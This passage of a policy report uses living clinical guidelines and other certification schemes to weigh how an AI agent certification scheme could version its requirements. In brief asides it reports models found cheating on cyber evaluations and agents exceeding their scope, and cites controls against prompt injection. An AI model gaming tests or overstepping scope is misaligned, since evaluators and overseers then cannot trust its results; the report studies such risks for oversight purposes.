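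This result is older than today's language models, which can probably screen more kinds of document and do it better, but their accuracy would have to be measured separately. The classifiers' task was also easy because reports of randomised trials follow a standard form, whereas a description of an AI agent leaking a customer's data might be in a court filing, a blog post or a software changelog. The panel still has to decide whether a trial found by a classifier should change the advice.

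Funding is the less predictable constraint, because most grants have an end date and living guidelines do not. The Australian government supported the stroke programme as a pilot from 2018, and some of the developers Wiles and colleagues interviewed were worried about continued funding. The Consortium recommends settling long-term support at the start and sharing the work between organisations in different countries. It advises developers to take the less important topics out of living mode if funding shrinks, instead of searching badly on all of them.

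When a guideline leaves living mode for any reason, the Consortium wants its developers to announce it, state the period for which they kept it current, and explain how they will update it from then on. Otherwise, readers could assume that an abandoned guideline is still current. Certification needs the same rule. AIUC's revisions depend on the income of one young company, and if it stopped making them, certificates already issued would still look current for up to a year.

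### What a standards body would search

A standards body has no equivalent of PubMed with its thousands of randomised trials. It would have to rely on incident reports, evaluations of AI systems and research on attacks. NICE's four triggers translate to these sources fairly easily:

| NICE's trigger | Possible trigger for an AI certification scheme |
|---|---|
| A relevant study that could affect a recommendation | An attack that works on systems meeting the requirement, or an evaluation showing that models can cheat on a required test |
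| A change in policy or legislation | A new legal duty, or a new edition of a standard that the scheme refers to |
| Withdrawal of a drug or a safety update | A developer withdraws a model, or someone finds a serious flaw in a widely used component such as an MCP connection |
| Data showing that the disease has changed | Incident reports showing a new kind of harm, or a sharp rise in a known one |

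The medical thresholds are harder to transfer. Waiting for 100 participants makes sense for a drug, because a small trial can easily mislead. But a single reproducible attack shows that the attack is possible, even if researchers tried it on only a few systems. For security requirements, a scheme would do better to base its threshold on how much damage an attack could do and whether it works on agents the scheme has certified, which it could check by adding the attack to the next round of retests. For instance, AIUC could commit in advance to reviewing requirement B006, which covers agents exceeding their intended scope, if a published attack succeeded against more than one in twenty certified agents.

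Incident reports, by contrast, describe real harm, but nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, and companies have reasons not to report their failures. A rise in reports may mean only that more people are using agents. Size thresholds suit this source better, since a single unconfirmed report should rarely change a requirement, while twenty similar ones probably should. As an insurer, AIUC would also see the insurance claims that certified vendors make, a source most standards bodies lack.

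Evaluations would mostly provide evidence about the requirements. After AISI found models cheating in its cyber evaluations, any scheme that relied on similar tests had reason to check its own for cheating. A scheme's routine results could also trigger a review. If every certified agent passes a test for a year, either agents have improved or the test has become too easy, and the scheme should try a harder test to find out which.

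Researchers publish much of their AI work as preprints, and medicine has had mixed experience with these. The Infectious Diseases Society of America included them in its early COVID-19 guidance on diagnosis, found them a huge drain on resources, and later accepted only published papers. A standards body that did the same for attacks on AI would learn of many of them too late. It would need to consider preprints and check the important claims itself. This is often easier for an attack than for a drug, because a competent tester may be able to repeat the attack in an afternoon.

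A certification scheme could also prepare for new evidence as WHO did for the tranexamic acid trial. Security researchers often tell a vendor about a flaw some weeks before they publish it. If vendors had to pass these warnings on to the scheme in confidence, its staff could draft and test the new requirement before the flaw became public.

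## How practitioners cope with frequently updated guidance

In 2023 NICE published 48 new guidelines and updated another 28, about three every two weeks from one organisation. Leong, Kallis and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis* and add that no widespread system tells doctors about such changes. A revised recommendation helps patients only if doctors hear of it, find the new text and can see how it differs from the old one. Certificate holders, auditors and buyers have to do the same with each AIUC-1 release.

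Researchers have often asked clinicians whether they like living guidelines but have rarely tested whether clinicians know what has changed, so much of the evidence on confusion is indirect.

### What users of Australia's living guidelines reported

In October 2020, Wiles and colleagues invited all 18,240 people on the Stroke Foundation's mailing list to take a survey about Australia's living stroke guidelines, which are updated continually. Only 178 (1.0%) answered any questions. Of the 156 who finished, 86% knew about the living guidelines and 74% had used them. 69% trusted them more than the earlier static versions, 66% were more likely to follow them and 58% intended to use them more often.

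With so few replies, these views probably come from people who already liked the guidelines. Of the 15 users interviewed, 12 had experience as medical educators or in quality improvement or evidence reviews. One liked knowing that "you are getting the most up-to-date information" after logging on. But a clinician can trust the website and still treat patients according to advice remembered from a visit last year, and the reported results do not include any test of this.

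Website data cover all users, not only volunteers. The number of people using the stroke guidelines online rose from 16,517 in 2016 to 53,154 in 2020. Page views rose from 7,013 in the three months before September 2017, when the Foundation released a complete new edition, to 28,131 in the next three months. The Foundation's living pilot began later, in 2018. In 2020 the site averaged about 23,000 views a quarter, fewer than just after the 2017 release but still far more than before it. The new edition may therefore explain much of the growth, but Wiles and colleagues had no figures from other conventional releases for comparison.

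The 2020 figures also average fewer than two page views per user for the whole year. The website of Australia's COVID-19 guidelines had a similar ratio by September 2022, with 1.2 million views from 625,000 users, according to *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*. Web statistics can count one person with two devices as two users, which lowers the average. Even so, most visitors seem to have looked something up once or twice, and few can have returned for every update.

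The COVID-19 guidelines are a harder test because the Taskforce updated them every week. *Awareness, Value and Use of the Australian living guidelines* (Millard, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) reports on 287 survey responses, collected in two rounds during 2020, and ten interviews. The Taskforce sent the survey through its 32 member organisations and social media, so the response rate is unknown, and some people may have answered twice. More than half the respondents had used the guidelines in their own clinical decisions, and over 90% rated frequent updating as very or extremely important.

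The interviews addressed more directly whether users noticed changes. The Taskforce highlighted updated recommendations on its website and in a weekly bulletin, and interviewees said this let them see quickly whether they had to change their practice. One kept the guidelines open in a phone browser. However, the interviewees were a few volunteers speaking to researchers who had helped produce the guidelines, and nobody checked whether they could name a recent change.

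In early 2022 the same team repeated the exercise with 148 survey participants and 21 interviewees. *Exploring the use and impact of the Australian living guidelines* (Millard, Elliott and colleagues, 2024) found that over 75% reported use of the guidelines in their workplace after nearly two years of updates. This is some evidence that frequent revision does not drive users away, but clinicians who had given up on the guidelines were less likely to answer.

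### Confusion that users reported and confusion that researchers expected

The clearest complaint in the 2020 evaluation was that different bodies gave different advice at the same time. Victoria, the state with the most COVID-19 cases then, had its own guidance. One respondent there called the national guidelines "helpful but not very useful for us", because staff had to follow the state's. Others asked the Taskforce to describe and justify the differences between its advice and state and international guidelines. Users of the stroke guidelines also mentioned a lack of consensus between agencies as a barrier.

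Frequent updating can make this conflict worse, though it did not cause it. If the national body changes its advice in a week and a state takes two months, their advice will conflict for most of that time, even if they eventually agree on everything. Neither evaluation reported how often this happened.

*Nephrologists' perception of the French national guidelines in nephrology* also provides some direct evidence of clinicians relying on outdated knowledge. The French kidney specialists interviewed for the study all knew that the national guidelines existed, but most had not consulted them recently, and their knowledge was sometimes obsolete. They had learned about the guidelines from colleagues, web searches and social networks, and complained that they received no official notice of updates. Such interviews can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

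Other clinicians depend on intermediaries. In *Evaluation of clinical guideline implementations for cardiovascular diseases by German general practitioners*, doctors named courses and medical journals as common sources of information, but also drug company sales representatives. A certificate holder could likewise learn about new requirements from a consultant who wants to sell help with them.

Users who find the current document may still be unable to see what is new. The study *Updated recommendations* examined how nine revised NICE guidelines presented their changes. The new documents recorded the change for 56% of the 296 recommendations that NICE had amended, replaced or deleted, and explained it for 27%. Some guidelines used coloured highlighting, others a bar beside the text, and one only a label. The two guidelines with the old and new wording side by side in an appendix scored highest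 for reporting. NICE had removed the original versions from its website, so the researchers had to obtain them from its internal files.

In the study, 62% of the recommendations in these "updated" guidelines had also not had their evidence reviewed for the update. A doctor who saw a 2013 date on the cover could easily have assumed that someone had rechecked the whole document that year.

These figures describe documents and don't show whether the documents confused anyone. *Updated clinical guidelines experience major reporting limitations* found similar gaps, with recommendations often not labelled as new, modified or unchanged, and concluded that this "might confuse readers". That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not test readers.

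The evidence on fatigue from frequent changes is even weaker. In *The updating of clinical practice guidelines*, a survey by Alonso-Coello, Martínez García and colleagues, some organisations that write guidelines warned that notices of every update could burden users. The researchers suggested letting each group of users choose its alerts. The survey did not include the doctors who would receive the notices.

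Clinicians themselves expected to cope well. Lorenz, Güler and colleagues (2023), in *Conventional and living guideline for schizophrenia*, surveyed 439 mental health workers in Germany about a planned living guideline:

- 97% wanted its recommendations updated at least once a year.
- 74% thought such updates would be a relief, because they could be more confident that their treatment was current.
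- Fewer than 10% expected to feel pressure to keep adjusting treatment.
- 38% wanted immediate notice of relevant new research, and only 3% wanted no notices.
- 64% expected difficulty in getting access to the guideline, compared with 20% for the print version.

These answers were predictions, because no living guideline for mental disorders existed in Germany at the time and the participants judged the idea from a description and screenshots. They were also thinking of yearly updates, and a team that has spent two years adapting to quarterly ones might answer differently. None of these studies measured fatigue in people who had been receiving frequent updates.

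### Trials of ways to announce updates

Leong and colleagues reviewed the methods organisations use to tell generalist doctors about new and updated guidelines. They describe four stages: a doctor becomes aware of a guideline, agrees with it, adopts it and then adheres to it. Putting guidelines online for doctors to look up does not solve the problem of awareness, because a doctor who has not heard of a change has no reason to search for it.

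From more than 10,000 papers, the team found 14 relevant studies. Only three were randomised trials. The studies in this table show the range:

| Setting | What doctors received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 501 doctors, randomised | Visits, feedback on their prescribing and computer reminders | More prescribing of the recommended blood pressure drug; no other significant difference |
| Spain, 43 primary care units, randomised | A presentation, workshops and a website with tools | Better assessment of heart risk in one group of patients; no other main outcome improved |
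| Portugal, 239 doctors, randomised | Individual visits from trained health professionals | No significant difference |
| Canada, 34 trainee doctors, before and after | Printed copies of guidelines | They felt more familiar with the content but did no better on a knowledge test |
| United States, 16 people, 11 of them doctors, no comparison group | Headlines on a handheld computer, with details by email | Half found it at least somewhat useful for keeping up to date |

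In the three randomised trials, doctors in the comparison groups received the guidelines in the usual passive way, such as by email or on a website. Compared with this, considerably more effort, including personal visits, improved one main outcome in each of two trials and none in the third. The trials also used a few guidelines that the researchers had chosen in advance, which is easier than keeping doctors up to date with everything relevant to them.

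The Canadian result shows how surveys in this field can mislead. If researchers had asked the trainees only how familiar they felt, the printed copies would have looked like a success. Most of the figures from the Australian evaluations are also self-reports.

Leong and colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to recommend any strategy for making generalist doctors aware of new and updated guidelines. *How are generalist doctors made aware of new and updated clinical guidelines* (2025), THIS Institute's summary of the review, adds that only three of the studies covered guidelines from more than one source, and that preventing "alert fatigue" needs more work. None of the 14 studies tested whether a version label or a summary of changes helps doctors notice a revision, so developers have to choose between them largely by judgement.

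Fan and Trbovich report in a *Simulation* editorial on testing guidelines that efforts to change clinicians' behaviour, such as education, reminders and audits, typically produce disappointingly small improvements in care. They want developers to test guidelines on users before publication to check that readers understand them as intended. Teaching may do better at increasing knowledge. *Health professions digital education on clinical practice guidelines* reviewed 17 trials with 2,382 participants and found that digital teaching improved knowledge compared with no teaching, though many of the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias.

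Guideline developers have high hopes for layered digital formats, which show a short recommendation first and let the reader open the reasons and evidence behind it. *The impact of a digital guideline version on schizophrenia guideline knowledge* (Halms, Gaigl and colleagues, 2024) tested one in 17 German hospitals. Some hospitals received the schizophrenia guideline on MAGICapp, the platform that both Australian programmes use, and the others received a PDF or print copy. Both groups had training and could join an online meeting with experts every two weeks.

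After six months, participants answered 46 questions about fictional patients. To pass, they needed at least 30 correct answers, including all five on the most important recommendations. The pass rate rose from 52.5% to 63.5% in the digital group and from 43.6% to 58.2% in the PDF group. The difference between the groups was not significant at either point. The PDF group reported consulting the guideline more often and feeling more certain about treatment decisions, while the digital group found its format easier to use.

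Halms and colleagues found that the digital format made little difference, but the guideline in their trial stayed the same throughout. This is the trial's main limitation as evidence about updates, because a digital platform's main advantage over a PDF is that guideline developers can replace one recommendation and mark it as new. Also, 97 of the 217 participants dropped out, mostly because they had changed jobs, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking whether anyone in the digital group logged in.

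### A rule that changed after hospitals had been scored on it

Guidelines are advice, but US hospitals have had to report their compliance with a rule based on one. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, scored hospitals on how quickly they gave pneumonia patients a first antibiotic. The limit was originally eight hours after arrival. The two organizations tightened it to four, relaxed it to six in 2007 and later retired the measure.

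The four-hour limit for giving antibiotics pushed doctors to treat patients before they were sure of the diagnosis. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics*, compared patients admitted to one hospital with suspected pneumonia in 2003, when the limit was eight hours, with those admitted in 2005, when it was four. More of the 2005 patients received antibiotics within four hours, which improved the hospital's score. But the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from about three quarters to under 60%.

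The effect may not have been widespread. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder, 2009) used a national survey of emergency visits and found no rise in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use after public reporting began. Wachter, Flanders and colleagues (*Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia*, 2008), however, considered the measure flawed, partly because its evidence came from patients already known to have pneumonia. They recommended that anyone running such measures build in a way to reassess them.

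The changes also made the scores hard to compare. A hospital that gave a patient antibiotics after five hours complied in 2003, failed in 2005 and complied again in 2008 without doing anything differently. A hospital whose score rose between 2005 and 2008 may have become faster, or it may have benefited from the looser limit. Someone reading the score needs to know which limit applied, just as a buyer needs to know which release a certificate refers to.

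The case is also a reason not to require immediate compliance with every revision. Hospitals reorganised their emergency departments to meet the four-hour limit, which lasted only a few years. If AIUC tightened a control in April and relaxed it in October, the certificate holders who acted fastest would have wasted the most money. Testing new requirements on a few volunteers before they bind everyone could catch some of these mistakes.

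### What applies to certificate holders, auditors and buyers

A certification scheme can refuse an audit report that does not name the release it used, whereas nobody can make a doctor state which version of a guideline a prescription was based on. Auditors would also need access to old releases, because settling a December dispute about a February audit requires the February text. NICE's removal of its original guidelines is a practice to avoid, and AIUC already does better by keeping a public version history.

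Certificate holders are also easier to reach than doctors, because AIUC knows who they are and could write to all of them on the day of a release. The letter could show the old and new wording side by side, as NICE did in its two best-reported guidelines, and give a reason for each change. If AIUC had documented its 41 control changes in July only as well as the nine NICE guidelines documented theirs on average, certificate holders would have found about 23 changes recorded and 11 explained.

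AIUC could ask each certificate holder to report, for every changed requirement that applies to it, whether its agent already complies and, if not, when it will. An acknowledgement from the vendor would not be enough, because the Canadian trainees felt familiar with guidelines without knowing them any better. Reporting would take more work than ticking a box, and auditors could check a sample of the answers. The answers would also show how many users know about a change a month after its release, which guideline researchers still lack data on.

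Buyers are more like clinicians. A bank may look at a vendor's certificate once, when it signs the contract, and it has no duty to follow the scheme afterwards, so sending every buyer a quarterly bulletin would probably achieve little. Millard and colleagues' respondents asked for a stable web address that always leads to the current guidelines. A certificate could carry a similar link to a page listing any mandatory requirements added since the audit that the vendor has not yet met.

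The conflict between national and state guidance in Victoria could recur in contracts. A bank's contract might require compliance with "the current AIUC-1 release" while the certification scheme lets the vendor wait until its next annual audit to update. After a new release, the vendor would be in breach of contract while still holding a valid certificate. Victorian clinicians followed the body with authority over them, and a vendor would presumably put the contract first. It would be simpler for the contract to name a release and a deadline for moving to the next one.

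Clinicians' enthusiasm for frequent updates is the finding least likely to transfer to AI certification. The Australian respondents wanted reliable advice on a new disease, and the Taskforce gave it to them for free. An AI vendor may have to rebuild part of its product and pay for another audit after a revision. Surveys of doctors therefore cannot show how many quarterly changes certificate holders would accept. A scheme's operators would have to survey the holders, including those who did not renew.

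## How other certification schemes have moved holders to new versions

A bank can name a release and a deadline in its own contract, but a certification scheme has to choose one rule for all its certificate holders. Schemes for government computer systems, information security management, card payments and medical devices have each chosen one. The Australian scheme for government computer systems is the closest to AIUC-1, because its publisher also revises the requirements about every quarter.

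### Australia's Information Security Manual

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called the *Information security manual* (2026), or ISM. No general law requires anyone to follow it, but government policy lets agencies put their data on outside cloud and IT services only after an independent assessor has tested those services. ASD endorses the assessors through its Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP).

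An IRAP assessment does not end in a certificate. The assessor rates each control, for example as effective, ineffective or not applicable, and reports on the system's strengths and weaknesses. A senior official at the agency that wants the system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. ASD's *IRAP Consumer Guide* (2025) tells vendors never to state that ASD or the government has certified their services.

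ASD closed its cloud certification programme in March 2020 and retired its list of certified services in July, which voided every existing cloud certification (Australian Signals Directorate, 2020). According to *ISM-1570*, a page on the history of one control, ASD introduced the requirement for regular assessments of cloud providers that same month. Agencies now have to read the assessment reports themselves instead of relying on a list of approved services.

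Four rules determine which release of the manual applies:

- An assessor must start with the latest release.
- If a new release comes out during the assessment, the assessor and the client may agree to switch to it. If a second one comes out, they must switch.
- An assessor who finishes testing the controls on an older release must then do a *delta assessment* against the latest one, to cover the differences.
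- Cloud and outsourced IT providers need a new assessment at least every 24 months, against the release that is current by then.

The first three rules are in ASD's *IRAP Common Assessment Framework* (2025) and the fourth is in the manual. Together they let an assessment fall one release behind during testing, but the assessor has to catch up before writing the report. The assessor doesn't have to cover a release that appears during the writing, so a report can still be one release behind when an agency first reads it.

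The 24 months work differently from a certificate's validity period, because the Australian Signals Directorate advises agencies that an older report may still be relevant. It advises them to ask the provider whether the report is still accurate and whether the provider has issued addendums. The government's Protective Security Policy Framework is firmer. Under its requirement 0109, which the consumer guide cites, cloud providers must have an assessment from the previous 24 months. The framework also changes, and the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* (2026) reports that the latest edition came out on 1 July 2026.

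A new release of the Information Security Manual (ISM) does not cancel an existing assessment report. ASD's rules contain no provision for this to happen, and Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 Changes* (2026), written by an ASD-endorsed assessor, states that a new version does not invalidate a current authorisation. This reading is unlikely to be self-serving, because assessors would get more work if each release required a new assessment.

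The official who authorised a system can still act sooner. The manual lists events that may call for a fresh look at the risk:

- a change in security policy that affects the system
- a new threat
- a control that turns out to work less well than planned
- a major security incident
- a major change to the system's architecture

If the organisation then changes any controls, it should complete another assessment. After that, the official can restrict the system's use, set an expiry date or revoke the authorisation. A new release therefore applies early to an already assessed system only if someone at the agency decides that it matters.

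### What ASD changed in 2026

ASD numbers its controls in order, so the numbers show roughly how many it added in each release:

| Release | New control numbers | Additions that concern AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 9 | 2, on unapproved AI agents and on consent for training data |
| June 2026 | Up to 20 | At least 7 |
| September 2026 | 44 | 7, all on AI agents |

The March and September rows come from ASD's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026) and *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026). The June total is the gap in numbering between them.

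Neither of two accounts of June's AI controls lists them all. Cybernion counts four, while IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes others. They also disagree on whether the control on AI-assisted detection is ISM-2116 or ISM-2117. Together they cover seven controls, three of which concern how AI applications behave. Organisations should stop applications that process classified data from reaching public data sources directly, configure applications to flag risky actions for human approval, and monitor them for departures from expected behaviour. A fourth control requires organisations to delete prompts and outputs when a user removes a chat. Under the other three, organisations should use suitable AI models when detecting security incidents, looking for weaknesses in their systems and testing software.

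ASD also widened its guidance on software development in June, so that "software developers" now includes AI. A provider that lets a coding agent write part of its product has to apply the same testing and traceability rules to the agent as to human programmers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) had already told organisations in the previous December's release to filter AI output for sensitive data, so Cybernion overstates the change when it presents June as the first time the manual treated AI applications as a target for attack.

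In September, ASD changed some of June's wording after only three months. ISM-2113 had required applications to flag actions that the organisation had defined as risky, and it now required human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. ISM-2118 had required security tests every year, and it now required them every six months. Both changes made the controls stricter, so a provider that had complied in June had not wasted its effort, unlike the American hospitals that reorganised to meet a four-hour antibiotic limit.

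New controls on AI agents, also introduced in September, overlap heavily with AIUC-1. Each agent should have its own identity and an entry in a register that lists its tools, permissions and owner. An agent should have only the tools it needs, and should treat anything it retrieves from outside as untrusted data to defend against prompt injection.

ASD makes it fairly easy to see which changes matter. Its change lists mark controls as new, amended or rescinded, and separate out edits that don't change a control's intent. In September, for instance, ASD replaced "users" with "human users" in 37 controls, presumably because AI agents now have identities of their own. Each control in the manual also carries a revision number and the month of its last update, so a provider with a two-year-old report can list everything that has changed since. In the manual, ASD tells returning assessors to concentrate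 on those changes and on changes to the system.

### An IRAP assessment that starts in May

Suppose a cloud provider that sells an AI agent to Australian agencies starts its assessment in May 2026, under the March release. ASD publishes the next release in June. If testing ends in August, the assessor has to check June's additions in a delta assessment, so the report will cover whether the agent flags risky actions, but it won't cover September's controls on agent identities. The provider can use the report until August 2028, and by then ASD will probably have published eight more releases.

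If testing had lasted until the September release, the assessor would have had to switch to that version and its 44 new controls partway through. The provider would have paid more and waited longer, but its report would have been more current.

Large providers use most or all of the time available. Anderson (2026) writes in *2026 Independent IRAP Assessments of Microsoft's Azure, Dynamics365 and Microsoft 365* that Microsoft reassesses its cloud platform every 24 months, the longest interval the manual permits. An assessor completed a full assessment of Amazon's cloud in June 2026, bringing the number of services assessed at the PROTECTED level, one step below SECRET, to 167. Chang (2026) writes in *2026 Phase 1a IRAP report is now available on AWS Artifact* that the documentation pack for customers addresses the September 2025 manual, three releases before June's. Chang does not say which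 release the assessor tested against, and it may have been a newer one. A customer would have to open the report to find out.

ASD could not easily demand a full assessment after every release, because assessors are hard to recruit. ASD's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020, last updated in 2026) requires prospective assessors to have Australian citizenship, two professional qualifications and five years' experience in information security. They must also complete a course, score at least 80% in an exam and obtain a security clearance, which ASD warns can involve a long wait. AIUC has accredited only a few audit firms so far, so it would run short of assessors sooner.

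### ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and its fixed deadline

ISO/IEC 27001 is the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC published a new edition on 25 October 2022, nine years after the previous one. It reduced the list of controls from 114 to 93, mostly by merging old ones, and 11 of the 93 are new.

The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, gave holders three years to move from the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, to the 2022 edition. It told certifiers to let all certificates to the old edition expire, or withdraw them, by 31 October 2025. After 30 April 2024, certifiers could no longer use the old edition for first-time certificates or for the full reassessments that come every three years. The Forum had originally set this deadline six months earlier.

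Existing holders moved to the new version by passing a transition audit, in which the certifier checked how the organisation had reviewed its risks and whether its new controls worked. The certifier could do this during a full reassessment, adding at least half a day, or during a surveillance audit, adding at least one day. The new certificate kept the old expiry date, so a company could not use the transition to delay its next full reassessment.

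An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate also lasts three years. During a transition that long, practically every holder has a full reassessment or a surveillance audit, and the certifier can do the extra work then, so certifiers need few additional visits. If the Forum had allowed only one year, certifiers would have had to fit all their clients' transitions into a third of the time.

Reliable figures on how many holders moved by October 2025 are hard to find. ISO's yearly survey depends on voluntary reporting, and even a complete count would not easily separate companies that missed the deadline from those that had decided to drop their certificates. The rule shows when old certificates stopped being valid, but not how much last-minute work certifiers had to do or whether they became more lenient as the date approached, which would be more useful for setting the next deadline.

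### PCI DSS 4.0 and its later start dates

Shops and payment companies that handle card data have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A council founded by the card companies writes the standard, and the card companies and banks enforce it by contract. Businesses show compliance every year with an outside assessor's report or, for most smaller businesses, a self-assessment questionnaire.

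The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0 of its payment card security standard, PCI DSS, on 31 March 2022, almost four years after version 3.2.1. Businesses could use either version until 31 March 2024, when the council retired 3.2.1.

Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, contained 64 new requirements, and only 13 applied immediately to businesses that used it. The other 51 counted as best practice until 31 March 2025, when they became mandatory. They included automated protection against phishing emails and tracking of the scripts that run on web pages where customers enter card details. Most of the requirements that needed new software were among these 51, and businesses could read the exact text three years before assessors enforced them.

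Some businesses still did not have enough time. In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the council removed the requirements on payment page scripts from the questionnaire for small online shops that outsource all card handling. Those shops instead had to confirm that their sites were not vulnerable to script attacks. The gap between publication and enforcement gave the council time to correct a rule it had applied to the wrong group, but businesses that had bought software early to comply got no refund.

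The council handled a smaller revision much faster. It published version 4.0.1 in June 2024 to correct and clarify the text, without adding or deleting any requirement, and retired 4.0 at the end of December. Holders got about six months to adopt the new wording, compared with two to three years for new obligations. AIUC could make a similar distinction, since many of its quarterly changes probably affect only the wording.

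### EU medical device certificates that the law had to extend

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017 to replace directives from the 1990s. The regulation required stronger clinical evidence and put more kinds of device under outside review. Notified bodies, which certify the devices, also had to reapply for their own authorisation, so fewer certifiers were available to handle more work.

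The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but legislators delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. Certificates to the old directives could last until 26 May 2024 at the latest. The European Commission counted them when it proposed a further extension in January 2023:

| When certificates to the old directives would expire | Number |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,387 |
| 2023 | 4,311 |
| January to May 2024 | 17,095 |
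| Total | 22,793 |

Three quarters of the certificates would have expired in the last five months. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates.

By then the regulation had applied for about 17 months. Even if notified bodies had issued all 1,990 certificates in that time, the rate would have been about 117 a month. Replacing the other 20,800 at that rate would have taken nearly 15 years, and the deadline was 19 months away. This estimate is crude because notified bodies were getting faster, manufacturers planned to withdraw some devices, and a new certificate might not replace exactly one old one, but no plausible adjustment would have closed the gap.

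If the certificates had lapsed, devices that hospitals relied on would have left the market, so in March 2023 legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024. It also could not make significant changes to the device's design or purpose during the extension.

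Those conditions required manufacturers to apply for a new certificate by May 2024, rather than have one by then. Manufacturers could control when they applied, whereas getting a certificate depended partly on how busy the notified body was. A rule like this from the start might have produced more applications before 2022. Without it, manufacturers had little reason to apply early, and many probably expected another delay after the first one.

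The same shortage could affect AI, because many of the AI systems that need an outside assessment under the EU AI Act are medical devices, so some of the notified bodies still working through this backlog will also have to assess them.

### What separates the four cases

| | Time between revisions | Time to move | Did certifiers have capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Security Manual | About 3 months | Until the next assessment, at most 24 months | Assessors are scarce, but return visits concentrate on changes |
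| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | 9 years | 3 years | Certifiers could add the work to scheduled audits |
| PCI DSS 4.0 | Almost 4 years | 2 years, or 3 for 51 of the requirements | Businesses already had yearly assessments |
| EU medical devices | Over 20 years | 7 years at first, now up to 11 | No |

The EU allowed by far the longest transition and had the most trouble. The amount of work per holder seems to explain this better than the time allowed. An ISO transition audit could add as little as half a day to a planned visit, while a notified body had to review each device against a much stricter law. Before picking a transition date, a scheme owner should therefore estimate how many hours of work the change will create for certifiers and compare that with the hours they have available.

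This explanation fits the four cases, but four are too few to prove it. The schemes differ in subject, cost and legal force, and any of these could have mattered. The EU might have struggled even with plenty of certifiers, since some manufacturers lacked the clinical evidence the new law required. Nobody ran the same transition at two different lengths, and none of the figures show whether systems or devices were safer afterward, so the cases don't show how long a transition should be. The only scheme with quarterly revisions issues no certificates, and its customers are government agencies entitled to read the full report, which puts them in a stronger position than a bank that receives only a certificate.

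### Why three years cannot work for quarterly revisions

If a scheme publishes a new version every *R* months and keeps certificates to the old one valid for another *T* months, then up to *T* / *R* older versions are valid alongside the latest, rounded up to a whole number. For ISO/IEC 27001, *T* was 36 and *R* was 108, so at most one older edition was valid at a time.

If AIUC adopted ISO's three-year transition period, with release 1 in January 2027 and release 2 in April 2027, certificates to release 1 would lapse in April 2030. Just before then, AIUC would have reached release 13, and certificates to all 13 releases would be valid.

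If AIUC gave holders three years to move to each quarterly release, auditors would have to know thirteen releases at once. A buyer comparing two vendors could find them certified to any of 78 different pairs of releases. After April 2030 a transition would end every quarter, but a vendor could meet its deadlines by updating every three years, going straight from release 1 to release 13.

Shortening the transition to three months would leave only one older version valid, but it would create the medical device problem, because each vendor would need to show compliance four times a year. A scheme with 100 certificate holders would have to do 400 assessments a year where it now does 100. If each took the usual four to eight weeks, some vendors would spend more than half the year under assessment.

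AIUC-1 seems to avoid both extremes by having no transition period, so only the twelve-month certificate limits how old a release in use can be. Up to four older releases could be in use at once, compared with eight under IRAP's 24 months. IASME's *Changes to Cyber Essentials for April 2026* (2026) describes a British scheme that updates its requirements once a year and issues one-year certificates, so only one older version is normally in use.

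AIUC could get the same result and keep its quarterly releases by borrowing the card industry's method. It would maintain a single current text and give each new mandatory requirement its own start date, such as the first of January after next. Every auditor would work from the same document, and a vendor assessed in August could see which requirements would apply to it in the new year. For an urgent flaw, AIUC could set the date a few weeks ahead, provided that certifiers could check the new requirement without repeating the whole audit, as IRAP assessors do in a delta assessment.

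## What happens when older products are exempted from new requirements

If a scheme gives each new requirement its own start date, every certificate holder must eventually meet it. A scheme can instead permanently exempt existing systems, as Article 111 of the EU AI Act does for many high-risk systems. Lawyers and economists have debated such exemptions for decades, mostly for taxes, pollution and buildings, and some of the longest experience with them comes from power plants and airliners.

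### Why exemptions may discourage planning ahead

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, treated changes in the law as one business risk among many. A company that builds a factory around one technology loses money if a better one appears, and nobody compensates it, so it has a reason to choose carefully. Kaplow argued that companies should generally face the risk of new rules in the same way, without government relief. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, separates two points in this argument: relief weakens the incentive to anticipate desirable changes, and people who want protection can buy insurance.

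Early in 2026, a vendor of AI agents might have had to choose between one shared login for all its agents and a separate identity for each, which costs more. It could have guessed that certification schemes would soon call for separate identities, as Australia's Information Security Manual did in September. A vendor that expects an exemption will choose the shared login, while one that expects to have to rebuild has a reason to pay for separate identities from the start.

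Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues less convincingly that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because one change causes losses for many companies at once. Insurers can cover house fires because few of their customers have one in the same week, but a new AIUC-1 requirement could affect most certificate holders on the same day. He concludes that, without insurance, new standards should generally be somewhat weaker than would otherwise be efficient.

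### When leaving old systems alone is efficient

*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) presents the main economic case for exemptions. For example, a factory might have installed a smoke scrubber five years before a better and cheaper model went on sale. A new factory should buy the new model, but the old factory would have to pay for a second scrubber, and society would gain only the difference in pollution between the two.

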